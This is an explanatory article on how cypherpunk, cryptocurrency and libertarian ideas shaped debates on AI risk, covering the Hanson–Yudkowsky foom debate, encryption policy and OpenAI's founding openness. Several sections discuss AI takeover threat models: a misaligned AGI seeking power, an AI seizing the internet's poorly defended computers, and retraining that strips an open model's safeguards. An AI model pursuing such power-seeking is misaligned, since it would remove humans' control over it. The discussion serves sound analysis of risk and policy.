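# How crypto, cypherpunk and libertarian ideas have shaped views on AI risk and regulation

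## What decentralists believe and how their view of AI risk differs

Decentralists want many people to share power over a technology, and they distrust remedies that concentrate it in a few hands. Since the 1990s, they have argued about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with researchers who fear that such systems will escape human control. Many decentralists think a government or company that keeps control of them is the larger danger. Their arguments have shaped disputes over whether developers should publish their models, whether states should license them, and how restrictive legislation should be. The outlook comes mainly from cypherpunks, cryptocurrency developers and investors, and free-market libertarians. These groups share members and much of their vocabulary, but they have no single view of AI.

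### The three communities

The cypherpunks began in 1992, when the engineer Timothy May and his fellow activist Eric Hughes started gathering cryptographers, programmers and hackers to discuss how encryption could defeat state surveillance. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) defines the term broadly to include movements, people, institutions and technologies that rely on strong encryption to change imbalances of power. John Gilmore, an early member, told a conference in 1991 that he wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". Such a guarantee does not depend on the goodwill of whoever governs, and the cypherpunks spent much of the 1990s fighting the US government's attempts to restrict encryption. Their politics varied more than their reputation suggests. May guessed in 1993 that about half the subscribers to their mailing list were strongly libertarian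 or anarchist and a fifth were liberal or left-wing. The state was also not their only worry. The cryptographer David Chaum, whose work inspired them, had warned in 1985 of a "dossier society" that computers would assemble from ordinary consumer purchases.

Cryptocurrency grew out of this milieu, and Ramiro and de Queiroz count Bitcoin, conceived in 2008, as a cypherpunk technology. The word "crypto" now has several meanings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the mathematical tools of cryptography, the economy of digital currencies, and a cultural movement that values innovation without permission and avoids reliance on trusted intermediaries such as banks. Many people take part in the economy without belonging to the movement. About 15 percent of American adults reported owning cryptocurrency as of 2021, according to *Political, economic, and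 governance attitudes of blockchain users* (2023), and that survey found that users differ along a recognisable political axis.

Crypto investors also have money at stake. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, Dixon, an investor, predicted that AI on its current course would favour companies rich in data and capital. He saw blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, as a counterweight. He may well be right, but he is also arguing for the products he invests in.

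Free-market libertarians rank liberty first among political values and want the state to do little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. They object to licences for AI developers much as they object to licences for other trades. Cypherpunks and crypto developers also tend to oppose a government gatekeeper for AI, but the three communities disagree about whether a dominant AI company is a problem. Free-market libertarians see nothing wrong with a company that grows huge by pleasing customers. Cypherpunks worry about databases of personal information, whoever keeps them, and crypto developers would like to build systems that need no intermediary.

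### The two dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Concentration of power means that a few firms, officials or states control AI or use it to control other people. At the extreme, either could become an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or make humanity permanently lose control over its future.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents misalignment and misuse as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system better than people at virtually all intellectual work. It argues that if an AGI had a goal its makers did not intend, power, resources and freedom from human interference would probably help it achieve that goal, whatever it was. An AGI able to dominate humanity would therefore have a reason to do so.

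Critics dispute that power is worth seizing just because it is useful. Sharadin argues that for most goals, extreme power is little more useful than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Others expect an AGI to act from many competing habits learned in training, with no single goal to maximise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that some goals have no limit in time or space, so more power always helps, and that the drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system. They also expect any system that deserves to be called AGI to be able to plan, and therefore to notice that power is useful. They consider the argument credible but do not claim it is established.

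Successful alignment creates a different risk, because an aligned AGI does what its controllers want, and they may want to rule everyone else. A would-be dictator has little use for an AGI he can't steer, so the research that prevents a takeover by AI also makes a takeover by its owners more practical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques that don't are possible in principle.

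People other than decentralists also worry about concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, lists it as a separate category and gives the example of three large AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies can concentrate power through their lead in data and computing power, and how states can do so through surveillance and automated administration.

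People disagree about the remedy because reducing one danger can increase the other. If a state licensed a single developer to train the strongest models, inspectors would have only one set of data centres to watch, competition would not tempt the developer to skip safety tests, and nobody else would hold a copy that might go wrong. But the lack of competitors would also give whoever controlled the developer, or the agency that licensed it, a tool that no one could match, and there would be no rival system to help expose or resist abuse.

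If developers instead released their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, no one could maintain a monopoly. But there would also be no way to recall a dangerous model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

Most real proposals fall between these extremes and involve the same trade-off. For example, a compute threshold spares small developers and academics by applying a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Decentralists reply that large firms will help write the rule so that only they can afford to comply. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the firms that legislators meant to restrain.

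*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) poses the hardest challenge to advocates of wide release. Nielsen argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous because of the power it would give its users, whether or not any system goes rogue. For example, a member of a doomsday cult might ask for help designing a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. One company's safety limits offer little protection if others build models without them or remove them from existing models. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen also asks, as a decentralist would, who decides which truths are too dangerous for an AI to reveal, but his premises still count against giving everyone the strongest systems.

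*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so someone who predicts disaster from it has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Decentralists can often use history to explain the harm, but explaining why correction fails is harder because it requires a view about how AI would weaken courts, elections or revolt.

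### Thiel's slogan and three meanings of decentralization

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the outlook an early slogan. On 31 January 2018 he appeared with the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) quotes him as saying "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." The technology site CTOvision quotes the same line in a longer passage, in which Thiel first said "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing" and then offered the political labels as a more ideological way of framing it.

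Thiel was talking about surveillance, as he explained to the radio host Hugh Hewitt five years later in *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (2023). He said that AI gathers and monitors data, and that China shows what a state can do with that. He granted that technologies are in some ways neutral and that much depends on their users, but he thought a technology could still tend in one direction. He was more dismissive of the idea that machines might destroy the world, complaining that conversations about AI "always get deranged very quickly".

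The slogan is perhaps half right about the two technologies. Training the strongest models takes computing power that few organisations own, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an oligopoly of five companies. But a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up much of that central control. Allen and colleagues also observe that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

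Much of the confusion comes from a word that covers three separate questions:

- Who owns the hardware on which a model trains and runs?
- Who may use the model and alter it?
- Who makes the rules, including what the model learns, when it comes out and what it refuses to do?

A system can be decentralised in some respects and centralised in others. A single company may train an open-weight model in its own data centre and decide alone what goes into it, but anyone can then change the model at home. Use is widely spread, while the company keeps the training hardware and makes most of the early decisions. A computing network may rent processors from thousands of owners while its founders keep the power to change the software. An elected assembly could write the rules for one public data centre, which would spread authority but concentrate the machines.

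The communities care about these questions to different degrees. A cypherpunk wants above all to run the model on a private machine. Many crypto developers hope to have a project's token holders vote on the rules. A free-market libertarian may be content with private ownership of the hardware, even by a few owners, as long as the law lets others compete. Allen and colleagues treat decentralized infrastructure and decentralized governance as separate subjects, and report no real adoption of either in mainstream AI.

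### Four positions on AI risk

People who agree in opposing central control can disagree completely about misalignment. Four positions recur.

- *Misalignment is a fiction.* AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger comes from the people who use them.
- *Misalignment is real but minor.* Systems will misbehave, and engineers will correct them step by step, as they did with earlier machines.
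- *Misalignment is real, but central control is worse.* The authority needed to prevent a machine takeover would itself threaten freedom more than the machines do.
- *Both dangers are grave and need joint answers.* A policy that handles one by inflaming the other has failed.

People who call misalignment a fiction or a minor fault have the simplest policy, which is to leave developers alone or punish harmful uses after the fact. Much of the writing of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for the fastest possible technological progress with few restrictions, takes this position. Its weakness, as Nielsen argues, is that existential risk doesn't require a rogue superintelligence, because his cultist needs only an obedient machine. Many people overlook this and conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

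Thiel has come to speak for the view that central control is worse. The blog post *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025) quotes him asking people who discuss existential risks to consider "another type of a bad singularity", by which he means a "one-world totalitarian state". A summary of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as Antichrist*, fills in the reasoning: AI is the only promising way out of stagnation, so whoever slows it in the name of peace and safety helps to build a stagnant global state. (Effective altruism is a charitable and intellectual movement that has paid for much AI safety research.)

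This claim depends on comparing tyranny with extinction. Past tyrannies have fallen, while extinction is final, which seems to favour accepting some central control. The reply is that AI could make a tyranny permanent; *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the prospect of "infinitely stable dictatorships". If that is possible, the two outcomes are closer in severity than they first appear, and the comparison then depends on which is more likely. The argument also needs an account of how a strong AI safety agency, which is far short of a world state, would grow into one.

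Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both dangers grave. They recommend making systems harder to subvert, developing methods that limit the harm an untrusted AI can do, and, above all, good governance. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a similar view of the dangers when he sets out d/acc, his programme of speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power. Addressing both dangers together is difficult in practice because it requires institutions strong enough to restrain AI developers but not too strong for citizens to restrain.

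### Where the reasoning divides

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence on whether these camps want different things or expect different things to happen. The study was first released in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has featured many leading AI researchers and executives.

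Two language models separately reduced each guest's remarks on AI risk to conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. The models sorted the premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and looked for premises on which the speakers contradicted each other. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that settling the root ones would resolve.

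The corpus contained 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Of 9,182 pairs, 82 percent contradicted each other outright. The two columns below would match if people disagreed about each type of premise as often as they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
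| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

So the guests mostly disagreed about what will happen and why. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are typical in that both regard extinction as unacceptable but make different predictions. LeCun expects AI capabilities to arrive gradually and spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gains a lasting advantage and good AI systems can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and failures that leave no second chance.

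This evidence has limits. One host chose the guests, and Koçak and colleagues analyse what speakers said without judging whether it was sound. Models did the sorting, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains of reasoning without reservation. The low figure for values is about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. It may not hold for who should govern AI, since a libertarian and a supporter of strong regulation could agree on every forecast and still want different laws.

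The study's catalogue of arguments also shows why the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" fit decentralists badly. Seven speakers argued that concentrated AI would enable authoritarian control, and Koçak and colleagues list them with the pessimists, alongside the twelve who feared a misaligned superintelligence. The optimists include two speakers who argued that rival AIs would keep one another in check, and one who argued that open source and competition would stop any single player from dominating the technology. A decentralist can hold all three views at once. One speaker took the opposite view of openness, arguing that publishing advanced systems before anyone knows how to align them could itself cause a catastrophe.

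## Cypherpunks, extropians and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Crypto and AI safety have some common origins in the mailing lists of the 1990s. There, designers of digital money argued with some of the first people to worry about superintelligence over whether advanced AI would arrive gradually or in one leap.

### Two mailing lists

The cypherpunk list had about 700 subscribers by 1994 and perhaps 2,000 by 1997. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, Timothy May (1992) predicted that encryption would let people trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate as a result. He wrote the manifesto in mid-1988 and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting. May expected officials to object that drug dealers and tax evaders would use the technology, and he conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid".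 He also foresaw anonymous markets for assassination, but he thought nobody could stop the technology from spreading.

The Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Their stated principles came to include "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises from many people's separate choices without a designer. In an introduction to *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May advertised the cypherpunk list to them and mentioned that some of its members wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

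Old messages show who took part in which list:

- **Hal Finney**, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment, was on both. Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, recalled joining the Extropians in August 1991, and he was writing to the cypherpunks by July 1993.
- **Robin Hanson**, now an economist at George Mason University, was on both. As a first-year graduate student Hanson (1994), in *Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates*, asked the cypherpunks for help with an article, and he was debating superintelligence with the Extropians by 1996.
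- **Wei Dai**, a cryptographic programmer, was on both. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts to the cypherpunks from August 1994 and to the Extropians from September 1997.
- **Nick Szabo**, a computer scientist who worked on digital cash, was certainly on the cypherpunk list by April 1993. The evidence for the other list is second-hand. The draft book *Digital Cash* calls him an Extropian, and May (1996), in *Re: extortion via digital cash*, names him among those active in discussions that ran across both lists.
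- **Eliezer Yudkowsky**, who went on to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was on the Extropian list by November 1996, aged 17. There is no comparable sign of him among the cypherpunks.

The Extropian mailing list began as a club for paying members, and nobody archived its early years, as Yudkowsky was appalled to discover (*Re: Nextropians*, 1999). Someone's absence from the surviving messages is therefore weak evidence that they weren't on the list in the first half of the 1990s.

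Dai connects the two worlds most directly. *b-money* opens by declaring Dai's fascination with May's crypto-anarchy, where violence is impossible because nobody can link participants to their names or locations. Such a community would still need money and a way to enforce contracts, which governments usually provide, so Dai proposed a protocol to supply both. Dai announced the proposal in *PipeNet 1.1 and b-money* (1998) and directed discussion to the cypherpunk list. The paper that introduced Bitcoin later cited *b-money*.

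By 2002 Dai was discussing friendly AI with the Extropians. In *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, Dai (2002) doubted that Yudkowsky's particular method would work, but saw no reason why a superintelligence couldn't create a successor that stayed friendly. Dai later wrote prolifically on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

### The fight over encryption

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government decrypt them. Schneier (1993), in *Clipper Gives Big Brother Far Too Much Power*, explained that each chip held a special key, used only to encrypt a copy of the key that scrambled the conversation. Anyone who held the special key could recover the conversation key from a tapped call and listen.

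The White House left private alternatives legal but promised to buy Clipper phones in bulk and restricted exports of competing products, hoping that Clipper would become the standard. *How to Protect Your Electronic Privacy* (Szabo, 1993), a handout for a libertarian meeting, described this as a subsidy meant to drive truly private phones off the market.

Hanson (1994), in *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?*, tried to work out whether wiretaps were worth saving. Police spent $52 million on 904 telephone taps in 1993, and Hanson raised the figure to $80 million to include spy agencies. He reasoned that the net benefit of a tap is the most that police would pay for it minus what they do pay. If they would pay *m* times the current price on average, the yearly benefit is (*m* − 1) × $80 million. Claims from the FBI's supporters implied a benefit of about $1.2 billion, which would require police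 to value taps at about 17 times their price.

Hanson found even six times hard to believe, because police could instead use informants or hidden microphones, or pursue other suspects. At six times, the benefit would be $400 million, and a 0.25% rise in the phone industry's costs would cancel it. He proposed letting phone companies set a price and each police force decide whether to pay it.

Hanson acknowledged that the estimate depends on police having roughly the right budgets and incentives. It also averages over ordinary cases, about 70 percent of them drug investigations, so it has little bearing on a rare catastrophe, the kind of harm people fear from AI.

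Clipper failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer on the cypherpunk list, found a flaw that let users use its encryption while blocking the government's access, and few people bought the phones anyway.

Export controls on encryption lasted longer. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence, and publishing it online counted as sending it abroad. Officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing printed encryption code but not a floppy disk of the same code.

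Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district judge sided with him, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found the licensing rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials could block publication without clear standards, a firm deadline or adequate court review. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they took no position on object code, the form of a program that a machine runs.

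The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so courts in the circuit could no longer cite it as precedent. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified officials. The case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

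A second case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), set a firmer precedent. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges must also consider what the code does when they weigh a regulation.

"Code is speech" therefore overstates what the 1990s cases decided. People still use the slogan to defend open-weight models and, in some states, right-to-compute laws. But a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, so they look more like object code than like Bernstein's source code. The 1990s cases don't settle whether weights are protected as speech, and courts may still decide that they are. The question has become more pressing since the US government applied export controls to AI models in 2026.

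Decentralists also take a practical lesson from how officials predicted disaster and lost control of the technology, yet no disaster followed. That is a fair account of the history, but the lesson applies only partly to AI. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and anyone could write or copy encryption software on a home computer. A model's weights are just as easy to copy once a developer has published them, but training the strongest models takes large data centres, which a government can find.

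### The quarrel before the debate

Yudkowsky based his early forecasts on a short calculation. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months because human researchers work at a constant speed. Once computers do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. Including the first 18 months, these times add up to 36 months, after which computing power "goes to infinity". He put the brain at 10^17 operations a second and computers at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years. Adding the final three years gave a date of about 2025, now past, for the Singularity, his name for this runaway growth. He admitted in the same message that the argument was implausible as it stood.

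In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Finney (1996) replied that he found the big picture plausible but not the timetable. He pointed out that faster computers already helped engineers design even faster ones, and that this feedback loop was producing steady exponential growth.

In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) questioned whether a superintelligence would understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and whether such understanding would lead to much improvement. Two years later he organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* around the writer Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the term "singularity", and invited Finney, Szabo and Yudkowsky among others. In the open discussion, Hanson contrasted Yudkowsky's expectation of a few big wins with his own view that progress in AI needs many small insights, a disagreement that made up most of their 2008 debate.

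### The 2008 debate, step by step

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their debate in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The two men used "foom" to mean an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but then lost most of its funding and dispersed without dominating any industry. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of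 small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then asked what determines how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead of the rest. He listed fifteen factors, including these:

| Condition | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Wider |
| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Wider |
| A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Wider |
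| Rivals can learn about one another's work | Narrower |
| Firms need inputs from one another | Narrower |
| Competitors share standards | Narrower |

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also said that the first AI to seize the internet's poorly defended computers might be able to keep other AIs out.

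In later posts Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools helped the team work but left its members' brains unchanged. In his view, evolution built the human brain and brains built everything else, but no scientist has been able to redesign the brain itself. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit, he thought, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

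He expected such a process either to stall or to accelerate rapidly. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely. He compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Physicists stacked uranium and graphite for weeks with little effect, until each fission set off slightly more than one other on average and the reaction began to grow by itself.

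Hanson accepted that growth might accelerate enormously. He expected this to come from software copies of human brains, which would be cheap to duplicate and would transform the labour market. But he doubted that one project could do it alone. He thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from a vast stock of knowledge and techniques, and that projects that trade and copy this content will outpace one that makes everything itself. He thought history was moving in this direction. One form of life had eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely because information leaked more easily.

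Hanson and Yudkowsky also used the word "friendly" differently. Hanson at first treated the danger as one competitor dominating the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than all others and still be benevolent, because its friendliness depends on what it ultimately values. This was an early version of the disagreement between people who fear concentrated power and people who fear misalignment.

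Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated again in person in 2011. Engelbart's case is weak evidence about a system that improves its own mind, since he never had such a system. But Yudkowsky had no measurement of how much a given gain in intelligence would help produce the next one, and his prediction of an explosion depended on that number.

### What Hayek, Miller and Drexler add to Hanson's side

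Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the economic basis for Hanson's view. Hayek argued that a central planner's main difficulty is getting the facts rather than doing the calculations. Most useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is late. It is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly, and often can't be written down. Prices let people act on it without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Hanson's plan for pricing wiretaps follows the same logic, because it lets the local police force that knows the case decide whether to use one.

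Applied to AI, the argument suggests that a closed project would lack much of the knowledge its system needed, however clever the system was. That knowledge would be in other people's heads, factories and software, and the project would have to trade to get it.

This argument has two gaps. Hayek was writing about human planners, who read slowly and forget. An AI that could take in far more information might centralise some decisions that no ministry could. Hayek was also explaining why a planner can't replace a market, which doesn't rule out one participant growing to dominate the market, perhaps by trading very well.

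In 1988 the computer scientist Mark Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed building markets inside computers. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek marketplace, programs would own resources and charge one another for services. A program would bid for processor time at auction and pay rent on the memory it occupied. If it couldn't earn enough to pay the rent, the system would remove it from memory. Programmers could collect fees whenever other people's software used theirs, so they could tell from prices what was worth writing. Programs could send requests to one another but could not alter each other's internals.

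Hayek gave Hanson a reason to expect that knowledge would stay dispersed. Miller and Drexler proposed a design in which a very capable system could be made of many specialised parts with different owners, so no part needed to be a general mind. Its rule against tampering also gives some protection from a part that misbehaves. However, the market works only while an underlying layer enforces ownership, and an AI that could break into that layer would not be bound by prices. A single company could also run the whole market on its own machines, and it would then keep its power even though the decisions were dispersed.

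### Many AIs are not necessarily safe

If Hanson is right that progress will be fairly slow and widely shared, the argument that one AI will suddenly take over the world is much weaker. People would also have time to notice failures and could copy one another's fixes.

Humans would not necessarily be safe even if no single AI took over. Hanson's own examples include farmers displacing hunters, who lost most of the world without any single farmer conquering it. A population of AIs that traded peacefully among themselves could displace people in the same way if people had little left to offer. The leaks that keep rivals level would also spread dangerous abilities, including to someone like Nielsen's doomsday cultist, who would need only one obedient system.

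Hanson answered in 2009 that people should care less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether AIs keep the law. He argued that AIs would need property rights and contracts to deal with one another, and that robbing humans would undermine institutions the AIs all relied on. This is a serious argument, but there is a historical counterexample. European settlers in the Americas respected property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Law protects those whom the powerful have reason to include, so Hanson's argument holds only if AIs continue to have reason to include humans.

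Neither forecast has held up well since 2008. Yudkowsky has written that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. But the strongest systems came from large companies with enormous data centres, and several of those companies stayed close to one another in capability, which fits Hanson's account better. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and general learning from data has since far surpassed that approach. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so the feedback central to Yudkowsky's argument is only beginning to get a real test.

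Hanson restated his doubts in 2023 by listing what a sudden takeover would require. A system would have to find an extraordinary way to improve itself, apply it across many fields, and develop aims its owners never intended, all without the owners noticing in time.

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals that AI systems acquire in training, so a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They want an international ban, with governments monitoring the advanced chips that training requires.

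Yudkowsky has since defended such a ban against Miller, who advocated computer markets in 1988. The Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a four-hour conversation in which the two share similar long-term goals. Miller argues that a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up dominant, which he considers the greatest danger. He might expect this because, if a ban stopped every open project and one secret project carried on, it would have no rival close enough to check it. But rivals help only if at least some of them have aims that people can live with, and Yudkowsky expects that none would.

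## OpenAI's founding promise to spread AI widely

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders made the decentralist argument that the best protection against misuse of AI was to put it in many people's hands. Their argument matters because they tried to act on it inside what became a leading laboratory. They weren't a crypto or libertarian group, though. Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Elon Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and most of the others were machine-learning researchers and engineers. Thiel was one of several donors who together pledged $1 billion. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman assured Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", a position at odds with free-market libertarianism.

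### How many AIs would keep a bad one in check

OpenAI's launch statement (2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should, "in the spirit of liberty", reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the original sentence as ending "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The founders also said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

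Altman and Musk gave their reasons for spreading AI widely in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes. Musk said people had to choose between many AIs and a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, so "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it.

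Suppose a criminal uses an AI to look for weaknesses in a hospital's computers. The hospital can use its own AI to find and repair them first, but only if that AI is roughly as good as the criminal's and does what the hospital wants, and if repairs are about as quick as attacks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, mentioned the first of these conditions in March 2016 in a draft answer to a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that many agents could restrain a bad actor if they had "about the same capabilities".

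### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?* six days after the launch. He mainly objected that Altman and Levy were arguing about who would use a superhuman AI while assuming that someone would be able to. He wrote that if Dr. Evil ever managed to use one, people should celebrate, because it would mean that somebody had kept control of it.

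Alexander proposed a different pair of characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and tests his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and wins any fair race by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him enough of a lead to finish testing. Open publication removes that lead. Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing it, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first switched on.

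Alexander also thought the founders were assuming slow progress. If AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human in a month or so, much as Yudkowsky had argued against Hanson, there would be almost no time when many people had comparable systems. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and the machines were obedient. But a monopoly would then frighten him much less, because competitors had overtaken Microsoft and the government could always break up or regulate a company that grew too powerful.

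Decentralists would find this last step the weakest. Alexander relied on the government to notice the danger and act for the public, but decentralists fear that it would take the technology for itself. He was also fairly unconcerned about rule by a company, and wrote that Google taking over the world didn't belong on the same scale as the likely destruction of humanity.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defended transparency in reply to Alexander. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources, which would mean that a careless stranger could not simply build one from a download. This forecast looks good in hindsight, but it also weakens the founders' case, because a published algorithm doesn't give an ordinary person an AI to match that of a company with a thousand times the hardware.

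### Bostrom's analysis

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander drew on, separated two problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Bostrom argued that openness would make the race closer, which would make the control problem harder to solve. On the political problem, he found it attractive that a closer race would make a small group less likely to capture the future, but it would also make the world less likely to achieve the global coordination that might prevent a catastrophe. He thought the net effect on the political problem seemed negative too, judged by existential risk.

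If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader's margin shrinks. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that engineers could add only once the rest of the system was working, and that took six months to design and test. A laboratory with a year's lead could pause to do this, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. A lead also matters if safety measures slow the AI down. A laboratory whose safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one can use it and stay ahead only if no rival is close behind. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

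He then considered a world in which attack is easier than defence, using the example of an organism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to protect against. The chance of avoiding disaster then falls as more independent groups get the means to make the organism, even if most of them are good people. To use made-up numbers, if each of ten groups independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that none does is about 90 percent. With a hundred groups, it is about 37 percent.

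Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would protect humans from a misaligned one. Competition among many *Homo sapiens* did not protect the other human species. Openness also makes it more likely that developers will build on the same published code, in which case their systems may share a flaw and fail together. He thought a version of the founders' vision could work, with AIs that have different goals competing for human customers as companies do, but that it might need a state strong enough to police the AIs. Without one, he suggested, people might have to seek safety by siding with whichever strong power seemed likely to win, as small principalities did in 17th-century Europe.

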